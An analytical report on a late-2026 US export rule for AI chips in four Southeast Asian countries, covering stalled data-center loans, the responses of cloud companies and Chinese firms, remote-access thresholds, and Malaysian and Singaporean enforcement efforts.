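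Banks outside the United States seemed less worried at first. Dina relays Bloomberg's November 18 report that roughly twelve bankers from European and Asian institutions said they were still lending on the same terms as before. In their view, a mistake would cost American banks more. But the survey a week later described Standard Chartered, Singapore's major banks and Citi as reviewing their data-center clients.

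The rule most clearly affected a loan to Aolani, a Singapore AI cloud company, for Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia that ByteDance would use remotely. Aolani had recently started inviting banks to join the loan, with the Singapore bank DBS as lead arranger, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). After BIS announced the rule, bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining because they feared violating it. The loan was on hold by November 18, one day before the rule took effect.

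At $3 million per GB200 cabinet, the price assumed for the 50-megawatt hall, $480 million would buy 160 cabinets. That is far above the remote-access threshold, so Aolani's supplier would need both licenses unless ByteDance used the chips only for recommender systems. Aolani said it had assessed the regulatory risk with its banks before the rule and was working with regulators to deliver the project "in full compliance".

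The banks probably weren't worried about ByteDance's ability to pay. Earlier in the year it had borrowed $29.6 billion against the revenue of its own business, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. But Aolani's lenders depend on ByteDance being allowed to use particular chips in Malaysia. If ByteDance's contract lets it stop paying when the service becomes illegal, those lenders are at risk however much money ByteDance has.

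Underwriters have promised the full $372 million loan to Digital Halo, a company backed by the investment firm Partners Group. The bank's decision not to join therefore doesn't necessarily leave the company short of money. It matters more to the underwriters, who need to find another buyer for that part of the loan. The reports don't name the underwriters or the bank.

GMI Cloud's $300 million loan is the only one of the four for a project in Thailand. It would pay for about 100 GB200 cabinets at the same assumed price. The expected customer is Tencent, a Chinese company. The reports don't name the private credit fund that stepped back, mention a replacement, or explain why GMI Cloud approached a fund, but funds often lend to young companies that banks consider too risky.

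### Zankore, a loan with American customers

Zankore's loan is the largest that the press named as delayed after the first report of the halt. The company is a venture of the Indonesian telecom operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, its Qatari shareholder Ooredoo, Nokia and Nvidia. In September, it signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia GPUs and build an AI data center in Indonesia with an initial capacity of 100 megawatts. By early December, it had drawn none of the money.

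Citigroup, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank underwrote the loan but had been unable to sell parts of it to other lenders. If they split it equally, each has committed $620 million, more than four times what Citigroup, JPMorgan and Industrial Bank each put into Bridge's 2025 loan. Banks that expect to sell most of a loan this large may become reluctant to underwrite another if they can't.

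The rule can't be the only cause of the delay. Faisal (2026) reports in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* that the banks had planned to finish selling the loan by the end of October, a deadline they missed more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule. Zankore had also not approved the financial model that other lenders' credit committees needed. The rule then added the destination license requirement, and the lead banks now want to get clearance from BIS through outside lawyers before they resume work.

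Nvidia had agreed to a six-year contract to buy up to 100 megawatts of any computing capacity that Zankore couldn't sell, but the terms were also still open on December 3, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026). The contract would cover the whole first phase if no customers came, but it probably wouldn't help if the chips never arrived, because there would be no capacity to buy.

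Nvidia has promised to support Zankore's loan, but it has also reportedly told server makers not to ship to Indonesia. Neither report on the loan says whether the halt blocked any servers Zankore had ordered. S&P Global Ratings has warned that it may lower Nvidia's AA credit rating over management and governance concerns, which would make the guarantee worth a little less.

The law firm Katten told clients that the main risk for lenders under the rule was a data center's mix of customers, not its location. Zankore is a partial counterexample, because its loan needs extra legal work solely on account of the chips going to Indonesia. Faisal says its customers are American, so remote access should cause it little trouble. Katten may still be right about which projects will eventually get licenses. Zankore's customers may also change, since it has announced plans to serve companies across Southeast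 Asia.

PaleBlueDot, a California AI cloud company, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea to serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Lenders are asking whether it needs a US license, according to the Reuters report. Neither the destination license nor the reported halt covers South Korea, so these questions can only be about remote access. This suggests that lenders would have become more cautious about Chinese customers in Malaysia even if Nvidia had kept shipping there.

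### How much lending is at stake

Loans to data-center companies in Asia-Pacific have grown from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in Faisal. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg article on November 28, describes this as the amount lent since 2023. Natixis gives a similar figure of $48 billion for syndicated loans since 2023, but only for Southeast Asia. Asia-Pacific also includes Japan, Australia and India, so the two figures must cover different kinds of loans.

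The data firm Dealogic estimates that borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers from January 1 to December 2, 2026, 45% more than in 2025. That implies about $25 billion in 2025, and the two years together already exceed Bloomberg's total for the whole period. Dealogic probably includes more types of borrowing. The four loans in Bloomberg's survey equal about a fifth of Dealogic's 2026 total.

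Only two weeks of the record year came after November 19, so it isn't evidence that lenders ignored the rule. But bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders weren't leaving Asian data centers, which can still be lucrative with the right borrowers. This fits the reports on individual loans, in which most lenders were waiting or asking questions.

It is much harder to tell how many existing loans depend on Chinese companies. Natixis puts loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants at $3.6 billion, or 7.5% of its total, and finds Chinese and Southeast Asian banks relatively exposed. That figure looks low, since Bridge's 2025 loan alone was $2.8 billion and the industry's own guess at the Chinese share in Malaysia was far higher. Natixis may have counted only loans from certain banks, or only projects whose Chinese connection is obvious from the loan documents. If so, many lenders will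 have to ask their borrowers who the tenants are to learn their own exposure.

### Risk transfers and lower valuations

A bank that wants less data-center risk can sell its loans to other lenders, but Bloomberg's survey found that buyers had become scarce. It can also arrange a risk transfer, in which it keeps the loans and pays investors to cover part of the losses if borrowers default. This usually lets the bank hold less capital against those loans and use the rest for new lending.

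CFi.CN reported on November 26 that news about the rule had slowed DBS's work on a risk transfer of roughly $1 billion. Even a delay could affect projects with no Chinese tenants, since DBS would have less room for new loans of any kind. The effect is probably small for a bank as large as DBS, but it would grow if several banks faced similar delays.

Buyers of whole data centers may also pay less. The same summary reports that a group including Blackstone might lower its offer for a portfolio of Asia-Pacific data centers. It doesn't give the original price or the size of the possible cut, and the survey came out before the halt was public. A small change in the return buyers want can change the price a lot. For example, a portfolio with $100 million of annual income is worth $2 billion to a buyer who wants a 5% return. If the risk of losing tenants makes the buyer want 6%, the same income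 is worth about $1.67 billion, or 17% less.

Share prices fell before both the rule and the halt. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of November 10 as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed, according to Teoh. DayOne's paused listing is another sign that investors had become harder to persuade.

Lower valuations can reduce how much developers can borrow for new projects, because banks often limit a loan to a share of what the building or equipment is worth. If a bank lends up to 70% of a building's value and its estimate for a $500 million building drops by 17%, the maximum loan falls from $350 million to about $290 million. The developer then has to find another $60 million or build less.

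### How long the delays may last

Singapore loan bankers expected GPU financing in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, according to Faisal's summary of the survey. On November 13, the Malaysian bankers had expected a slowdown of up to six months. The two groups were discussing different loans, but the rule had probably also made bankers more pessimistic, because they had vaguely feared new controls and now faced a licensing system that nobody had used yet.

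S&P Global Ratings wrote on November 24 that operators and lenders would probably remain careful about new developments even if Washington reversed the rule immediately, because they had seen how far US policy could reach. Lenders may have another reason to wait, because by early December rents on some long-term GPU leases had fallen sharply and AI developers were reselling capacity they had rented but didn't need.

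Six to twelve months after the survey would be late May to late November 2027. A normal license review is much shorter, and Nvidia could end the halt at any time. A cloud company that got its license in March and was free to order servers could therefore still be waiting for a bank loan.

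## How cloud companies and their Chinese customers responded

Chinese customers changed their plans most visibly. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report of December 2 carried by AsiaOne. The report links the shift to new US restrictions, so the November rule probably caused it, rather than the halt.

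American cloud companies appear to have said nothing in public about their server deliveries in the region. No AI cloud company based there has announced that it applied for a license.

### American cloud companies

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle all have large plans in the four countries. The table lists investments that the companies announced in 2024.

| Company | Announced investment | Date announced |
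|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $2.2 billion in Malaysia, each over four years | April and May 2024 |
| Google | $2 billion in Malaysia and $1 billion in Thailand | May and September 2024 |
| Amazon | $9 billion in Singapore by 2028 and $6.2 billion in Malaysia by 2038 | May and August 2024 |
| Oracle | More than $6.5 billion in Malaysia | October 2024 |

The Malaysian plans alone add up to about $17 billion. That money pays for much more than AI servers, and some of the data centers have already opened, so the totals can't show how many Nvidia machines each company was waiting for in November.

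It is also unclear whether the US-headquarters exclusion has allowed their server deliveries to continue. The exclusion lets suppliers ship to these companies without a destination license, but the halt may cover them anyway. Their silence is consistent with either normal deliveries or a delay too short to mention to investors. Analysts will soon be able to ask, since Oracle usually reports quarterly results in December and the other three around the end of January.

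The exclusion requires monthly reports, but sources differ on who must file them. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the American companies must, while Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must. If the law firm is right, Dell would have to set up the reporting before it could rely on the exclusion for a Microsoft order in Johor. That should take much less time than getting a license, because the reports don't need approval.

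The exclusion depends on who receives the chips, so it should still apply when an American company rents a data hall from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator. American companies may be able to negotiate lower rents with operators that have lost Chinese tenants.

Three of the four also design their own AI chips (Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia), and the reported halt covers only Nvidia's. Google could therefore keep filling a Malaysian data hall with TPUs even if Nvidia shipped nothing, though this would not help much if a customer's software runs only on Nvidia hardware. Oracle has no AI chip of its own and buys from suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD, so a long halt would probably hurt it more than the other three.

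The rule could also bring American companies new business. A Malaysian bank that can't get enough computing power from a local cloud company can rent it from Amazon without either side needing a license. Nobody has published figures showing such a shift. But if destination licenses take months, American companies will be the only ones able to add advanced chips in the four countries, provided Nvidia ships to them.

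### AI cloud companies based in the region

Cloud companies based in the four countries depend on the destination license, and BIS lists no exemption for governments or national AI projects in its summary of the rule. Suppliers therefore need a license to provide new Nvidia chips to YTL, which developed the Malaysian language model ILMU, to Zankore, and to Singtel, a Singapore telecom group that rents out GPUs.

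The closest thing to evidence of an application comes from two of the delayed loans. Aolani said it was working with regulators on its ByteDance project, and Zankore's lead banks want outside lawyers to get clearance from BIS. Neither shows that anyone applied, though a supplier could have applied and told only its customer.

A cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution", which helps explain why so little has happened. BIS has long had an online system for license applications, but its form is designed for shipments. Applicants must list the goods, their value and who will receive them. The operator of a data center that already serves a Chinese customer isn't shipping anything, so it would have to guess whether it needs one license per customer or one for the whole building, and whether a new contract requires a new application.

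BIS itself may have needed time to settle these questions, since others wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

The Malaysian government was also waiting. On November 18, its trade minister said it would notify the country's 117 data-center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The text of the rule was already public by then, but companies lacked instructions for following it.

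The Financial Times published the complaint on November 26, 83 days before the February 17 deadline for existing services to Chinese customers. A full license review can take longer than that.

Cloud companies can still collect evidence about their customers while they wait. Neither BIS nor Nvidia has published a list of acceptable documents for the new licenses, so the last column below is mostly an informed guess.

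| What the company must establish | Why it matters | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered | This decides whether the remote-access limits apply | Company registers, and records of where managers and directors work |
| Who owns or controls the customer through other companies | BIS expects checks on indirect ownership | An ownership chart that goes up to named people |
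| How much computing Chinese customers can reach in total | The limit covers linked data centers together | Caps in contracts, and logs of which chips each customer uses |
| What a Chinese customer runs | Recommender systems are exempt | Contract terms and regular usage reports |
| Whether the cloud company is a real business | BIS gave diversion as its reason for the destination license | Site inspections and calls to customers |

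The last row has a precedent in Nvidia's white list of Asian buyers. Nvidia sent inspectors to buyers' sites and called their customers when it drew up the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Most of the previous buyers failed, so many AI cloud companies in the region probably don't have this evidence ready. A company that passed could reuse much of its evidence in a license application, though Nvidia was checking buyers for its own purposes and BIS may ask for more.

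Good records may also matter to lenders. Samuel Tan, the Johor property consultant, told Mustaffa that projects with "no clear way to comply with US rules" could struggle to get funding. A small cloud company with ten well-documented Malaysian customers may therefore be in a better position than a large one that has never asked who its customers' parent companies are.

### What the Chinese companies said

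All three Chinese companies are named as customers in the loans that lenders delayed in November, but no report through December 6 describes any of them cancelling or rewriting a lease in the region.

Tencent was one of the first to comment, on its November 18 earnings call. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly does inference (running models that are already trained). According to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026), a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips was enough for inference. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

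Lau's remarks suggest that existing leases are at risk as well as planned ones. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese companies had less advanced computing "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". That fits the rule, which gives existing services only a 90-day grace period.

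Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter, just before the rule, was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier. If much of that was spent on AI hardware in China, it would help explain why Mitchell was calm about inference.

Alibaba was more worried about the near term. On November 19 it warned that the rule could affect some of its data-center expansion outside China, and said it was still assessing the consequences. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%, then return to 50% or more by 2028.

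Alibaba's AI and cloud business took in 61 billion yuan in the quarter, or 244 billion at an annual rate. A year of 53% growth would raise that rate to about 373 billion yuan, compared with 317 to 354 billion at the slower growth rates of 30% to 45%. The difference is 19 to 56 billion yuan, or roughly $3 billion to $8 billion, a year. The rule might not account for all of it, since very fast growth tends to slow anyway.

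Alibaba also plans 20 gigawatts of data centers but may scale the plan back until its own chips are ready, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), an article on a small markets site. If it does, it seems most likely to cut sites outside China, because the rule applies to American chips there and the company can't yet replace them all.

ByteDance has no public earnings calls where analysts could ask the same questions. In September, well before the rule, it was considering spending up to $70 billion a year on AI infrastructure. The Next Web reported that it was already using custom chips and Qualcomm chips for inference. The budget change Reuters reported therefore speeds up something ByteDance had already started.

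The amount of computing the three could lose is harder to determine. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access through overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If China lost all of that access, it would need 50% more computing from its other sources to compensate. The estimate predates the rule and covers data centers worldwide, so the loss in Southeast Asia alone would be smaller.

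### Lawful options for Chinese customers

A Chinese company that wants to keep a large service in Johor needs its host to get a remote-access license. Aolani's statement about working with regulators is the only public sign that a host may be trying to get one. BIS promises to review each application on its merits, but it also wrote that the rule would "undermine" the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. An application to train ByteDance's next large model would therefore look weak, though one to run a shopping assistant for customers in Indonesia might do better.

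Some Chinese companies may not want to ask Washington for permission, because the host would have to describe their computing to an American security agency and Beijing has called the new rules "economic coercion". Permission also does not guarantee delivery. Chan reports that Nvidia is "no longer shipping" its H200 chip to China, although the Trump administration had approved some sales.

A customer can also stay below the threshold, which allows up to 757 H100 chips. If all 757 were used to train a model and ran at 40% of their top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, they would do about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate, it would take about 386 days to train a model with 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A model that needed a tenth as many operations would take about 39 days.

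The small allowance is therefore useful for research, smaller models and inference, but it can't replace the deals Chinese companies were making. Aolani's $480 million loan would pay for about 11,500 GPUs at the price assumed earlier, but only 300 GPUs of that type fit under the threshold. ByteDance would have to give up more than 97% of the chips to stay under it. None of the three has said it is shrinking a lease to get below the threshold.

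ByteDance has the most to gain from the exemption for recommender systems, and Alibaba could use it for its shopping sites. BIS put the exemption directly after the 90-day deadline in its summary, which suggests that the exemption also covers services that were already running. No company has publicly said it relies on the exemption.

Its main limit is that recommender systems are becoming harder to separate from other AI. A shopping app may use a language model to read product descriptions before it ranks them, and BIS could decide that this step isn't exempt. The host also can't easily see what a customer's programs do. A cautious host might ask the customer to keep recommender work on separate servers. That would make the promise easier to check, but the chips would go unused whenever those servers were idle.

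A Chinese company that leaves Johor for Japan or South Korea faces the same remote-access threshold there, which is why lenders had questions about PaleBlueDot's Korean site. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers would gain more from moving because it would escape the destination license. No company had announced a move for this reason by December 6.

Among the companies' options, the evidence is strongest for Chinese chips. Wu also told analysts that Alibaba's progress with domestic computing was ahead of its expectations, and that chips from its T-Head division could already support training very large models. Lau predicted that every Chinese company would eventually have to rely on domestic suppliers.

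Wu had good reason to reassure investors on the earnings call. He expects T-Head's production to increase in 2027 or 2028, so Alibaba may have a good enough chip long before it has an adequate supply. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI companies still depended heavily on Nvidia's best chips. ByteDance's custom chips face a further obstacle if a factory outside China makes them, because the November rule also tightened checks on such factories.

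Buying Chinese chips may be the worst of the five options for data centers in Southeast Asia. A Chinese company that gets a license or stays under the threshold still rents some capacity in Johor, but one that buys Chinese chips will probably install them in China, where it faces no American limit on how many it uses. A Johor data hall intended for that customer would stay empty even after Nvidia resumed shipping.

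### Switching to AMD, Google or Huawei chips

By December 6, no data center in the four countries had publicly announced a switch from Nvidia servers to another supplier's. Because of the rule, they would gain little by switching to another American supplier.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips and computers in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory. These classes depend on a chip's performance, not its manufacturer. A data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls into 3A090. AMD's MI300X can do about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900. Google's Ironwood TPU has a TPP of about 36,900. Both are far above the threshold, so a supplier needs a destination license to ship either one to a Malaysian cloud company.

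The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers works the same way. Exceeding it takes 758 H100s, 574 MI300X chips or 326 Ironwood chips.

AMD's one advantage is that a buyer could get its servers sooner if BIS granted a license for them while Nvidia was still refusing to ship. But the cloud company would have to adapt its software, and perhaps the cooling in its hall, and its lender might have approved a loan only for Nvidia hardware. Switching to AMD might be justified if the halt lasted a year, but not if it lasted a few weeks.

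Google mostly rents out its TPUs from its own data centers. A Malaysian company could therefore rent them without importing anything, but this would not help a local cloud company fill an empty data hall.

Huawei's Ascend chips are Chinese, so they don't need a destination license as Nvidia's do. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export controls, because they had probably been designed or made with American technology without permission. Less than a week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day.

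Huawei chips are also likely to be hard to get. If Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all want more Chinese chips in 2027, Huawei will have plenty of buyers at home. A cloud company in Johor would be competing with them for chips that could get it in trouble with the US government. A bank that is already nervous about Nvidia servers is also unlikely to lend against Huawei ones.

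## How the governments of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia responded

Malaysia's government has been the most active in public. It advised data centers to shut out the blacklisted Megaspeed companies, asked Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips, and was still negotiating with the United States on December 6. Singapore offered to help American officials conduct their own checks there. Neither government seems to have commented on the halt itself.

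Most official statements came too early to be about the halt, which The Straits Times reported on November 26. Singapore's ministers spoke about the November rule between November 16 and 18, and its prime minister spoke about Megaspeed on November 24. Malaysian leaders spoke again on December 1 and 6, but they discussed US export restrictions in general.

This focus on Washington makes sense even for a government that mainly wants the servers to arrive, because clear instructions or quick licenses from BIS would remove Nvidia's only reported reason for the halt.

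### Malaysia's advice on the blacklisted companies

The US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23 (November 24 in Southeast Asia), and Malaysia responded the same day. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) would notify every data-center operator in the country and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services, Tan reports.

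Three of the seven listed companies are in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions), two are in Malaysia (Speedmatrix and MSFusion), and one is in Thailand (Megaspeed Thailand). The seventh, PT Megaspeed International, is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary ("PT" marks an Indonesian limited company). Press reports counted it as Malaysian, but MITI corrected this, saying that MIDA's records showed no such company, operator or tenant in Malaysia. Because of the error, an Indonesian data center that searches the list only for Indonesian companies could miss it.

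The advice goes further than US law, which doesn't require landlords to evict the seven companies. It is unclear whether operators have to follow it. Tan describes advice, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes an order to all 117 approved projects. MITI threatened action against anyone who broke the law, but announced no penalty for ignoring the advice. Still, MIDA handles investment approvals and tax incentives, so operators that hope to expand have good reason to comply. On the day of the notice, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would drop Speedmatrix.

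Evicting Speedmatrix makes its chips harder to trace, a drawback the ministry didn't address in its statement. Inspectors can count the servers while they stay in a known building, but a company that loses its space has to move, sell or store them. The government could reduce this risk by recording the serial numbers before the servers leave. It may have done so, since officials had already visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but MITI described these visits only as "regular monitoring".

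### What Malaysia's chip permit covers

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or to ship them through Malaysia to another country. The requirement comes under the Strategic Trade Act, a 2010 law on goods that could help build weapons. The law also requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before they export an unlisted item that they suspect someone will misuse.

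The table compares the permit with the US licenses for a Malaysian AI cloud company that owns Nvidia H100 servers. It covers the case where no American buyer is involved.

| What the company does | Malaysian permit | US license |
|---|---|---|
| Brings new servers into Johor | No | Destination license |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese company | No | Remote-access license |
| Sells its servers to another Malaysian company | No | Destination license |
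| Sends its servers to Singapore | Yes | Destination license |
| Sends its servers to China | Yes | License under older US controls |

The Malaysian permit deals only with smuggling, so it can't release a server that Nvidia is holding at a factory. It could still help Malaysia's case in Washington, because BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason for the destination license.

The permit applies to chips "of US origin", which could leave a loophole. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has most of them made in Taiwan, so someone accused of smuggling them might argue that they are Taiwanese. The ministry clearly meant to cover these chips, and defining them by their performance would remove the ambiguity.

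### Why Malaysia struggles to enforce it

Customs officers can tell whether chips have gone missing only if they know how many came in. Inspectors who find 400 servers, for example, won't know that 100 are missing unless someone recorded that 500 arrived. Importers file customs declarations, but ordinary tariff codes group AI servers with other computers, so the declarations may not identify the chips.

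On December 1, five days after the first report of the halt, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament that this was a serious problem. Authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Johari wanted Washington to "give us a list". The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026) reports that the list should cover companies and data-center operators. The News International adds that Malaysia could use it to track shipments in a public registry, though companies may object to showing competitors how many chips they own.

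Washington could provide part of such a list fairly easily, because BIS will learn the names of many future buyers from applications for the destination license. US law normally keeps these applications confidential, but the commerce secretary can release information in the national interest, and helping another government catch smugglers would seem to qualify. Buyers of chips that arrived before November 19 are harder to identify, because BIS has no applications for most of those sales. Nvidia and the server makers probably have the best records of them.

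Malaysia could also collect much of the information itself. Only 55 of its data centers are operating, so the ministry could ask each one to name its tenants, then ask the tenants what they had imported. MIDA already knew enough about tenants to say that PT Megaspeed wasn't among them. But Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their final users, so the government might need a new regulation to get complete answers. Requiring import licenses would provide the missing information for future shipments, but it would further delay companies already waiting for BIS and Nvidia.

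On November 13, MITI said it was checking with customs for illegal re-exports, Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had "not been any indication" that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, according to Teoh. His statement is weak reassurance because, by the trade minister's own account, the government doesn't know who imports the chips.

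Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin announced the review to parliament on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that Malaysia would conduct the review under its own laws, while data centers that wanted advanced American chips would also have to follow US regulations. According to the headline of an earlier article they link to, Malaysian police had been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. This seems to conflict with Johari's November 10 statement that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, although the police may have been looking at other companies.

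Even if the review finds that no Malaysian law was broken, the chips may no longer be in Johor. Megaspeed grew fastest in 2024, and Malaysia did not require a permit to send its servers abroad until July 2025, though a false customs declaration would still have been illegal. The US government would probably still want to know where the chips are.

### Malaysia's talks with Washington

On November 18, Johari said Malaysia was seeking clarification of the rule through the US embassy and trade representatives. Malaysiakini reports that he asked about licensing requirements and about data centers that provide services to third parties. These topics roughly match the two licenses, so the ministry had identified the right questions two days after the announcement. It isn't publicly known whether the ministry has received answers.

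By December 1, Anwar had said Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, which The News International puts at RM233 billion (about $57 billion). But he would not agree to conditions that prevented China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia.

The November rule contains no such condition. A Chinese company may still build a factory in Penang or own a data center full of ordinary servers. Malaysia could therefore accept the whole rule and keep Anwar's promise. He may have been responding to a private request from US negotiators or trying to prevent a demand he expected. The promise also reassures Chinese investors.

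Anwar sounded more worried on December 6. He had asked Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to assess how the US restrictions affect the semiconductor industry and to speak directly to chipmakers and manufacturers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as calling the matter "quite worrying, although the situation remains under control for now". He also said "we are still negotiating" but apparently didn't say whether Malaysia wanted an exemption, faster licenses or only clearer instructions.

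Anwar also said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Few of these can be permanent data-center staff, since the 27 projects Malaysia's task force had approved by July should create only 4,053 jobs. He probably meant the much larger industry that packages and tests chips. The destination license doesn't directly affect most of that work, because it controls advanced chips coming into Malaysia. The rule's tighter checks on companies that package advanced chips could affect some of it, and US import restrictions could affect far more.

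Malaysia is trying to negotiate alongside its neighbors. Anwar said he had discussed the issue with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and that the two countries had begun working out a joint response. He was also talking to leaders of several other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) about a common position.

ASEAN members may find it hard to reach a common position. Only four of the 11 are on the destination-license list, and the other seven could attract projects that leave Johor. Those seven still have a reason to help, because the U.S. commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Malaysia and Singapore also have somewhat different priorities. Many of Malaysia's planned data centers may depend on Chinese customers, while Singapore has mostly talked about its reputation and its companies' access to chips.

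### Singapore offers to help with US checks

Singapore says it enforces its own laws and leaves the enforcement of American export controls to the United States. On November 17, after the ASEAN summit in Manila, Lawrence Wong responded to the rule BIS had just announced. He said the government could facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore and would act firmly against those that used the country to get around other countries' controls.

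He expected its effects to be manageable because few of the chips sold through Singapore go there. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that, according to 2025 statistics, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales but only 1% of the chips were used in the country. If both figures are shares of Nvidia's worldwide business, about one in 22 of the chips billed in Singapore stayed there and the rest went straight to other countries.

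Billing a sale in Singapore doesn't by itself mean that it needs a destination license, which supports the prime minister's calm about the trade figures. But he said the government cared more about the chips that companies and data centers in Singapore use, and those need a license unless the buyer is American. He made these remarks nine days before the first report of the halt, so they don't show that he considers the halt manageable.

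A week later, in Canberra, he said Singapore was sharing information with the US government and trying to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Neither side has published the terms. The nearest precedent is the inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, when BIS officials checked goods and documents, and whether the company was using the chips as it had promised.

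Inspections in Singapore are of limited use because most of the chips are elsewhere. American officials can read a company's contracts and invoices at its Singapore office, but they would have to visit Johor or Jakarta to see whether the servers are still in their racks. The mechanism would therefore work much better if Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia agreed to similar inspections.

Singapore's investigation has run into the same difficulty. Police and customs began looking into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, four months before they learned that BIS was also interested. To check what the companies told them, they needed records from the United States and the other countries where the servers had gone. Lawrence Wong said "not all" of the information Singapore had requested from the Americans was forthcoming. Digital minister Josephine Teo said the server maker Supermicro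 had also helped very little, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

Teo declined to guess why the Americans had withheld information, and pointed out that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for doing so. A criminal investigation is an obvious one, because shared evidence can leak to a suspect. Still, Singapore and Malaysia share the fair complaint that Washington wants them to stop diversion while the United States holds much of the information about who bought the chips.

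It is less clear how well Malaysia and Singapore have shared information. MITI said on November 13 that it was working closely with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, but Anwar said the same day that Malaysia had received no formal request from either country about Megaspeed. Singapore had said on November 12 that it had asked for information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions". Malaysia would be an obvious one to ask, because Speedmatrix is there. The police forces may have talked informally, or Singapore may have asked other jurisdictions.

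### Singapore's advice to companies and its request for access

Singapore has given companies less specific instructions than Malaysia has. Teo said the government doesn't condone anyone using an association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. She also mentioned the roughly 6,000 American companies in the country, whose confidence the government wants to keep. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong gave a similar warning on November 18. In these statements, neither official told data centers to drop particular tenants, even though three of the seven blacklisted companies are Singaporean.

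The difference may be partly practical, since Megaspeed's servers were mainly in other countries and a notice to landlords in Singapore might have had little effect. It also fits Singapore's legal position, as telling landlords to evict companies because the United States had blacklisted them would look a lot like enforcing American export controls.

Singapore's government has been meeting affected businesses to learn how the rule will change their plans, and asking US officials how they will implement it. On November 17, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US agency BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements to give users in Singapore "trusted access" to advanced American technology, and discussed the need for clear and consistent rules for legitimate business.

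Trusted access could mean exempting approved Singaporean buyers from the destination license, which would be the most useful option for an AI cloud company. It could also mean faster reviews for companies that accept inspections, a smaller concession that would be easier for BIS to grant. Neither government had announced any such arrangement by December 6. Even with an exemption, a buyer would still need Nvidia to allow the servers to ship.

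### Thailand and Indonesia

The main English-language reports on the rule, the blacklisting and the halt quote no Thai or Indonesian officials, though officials in those countries may well have commented in the local press.

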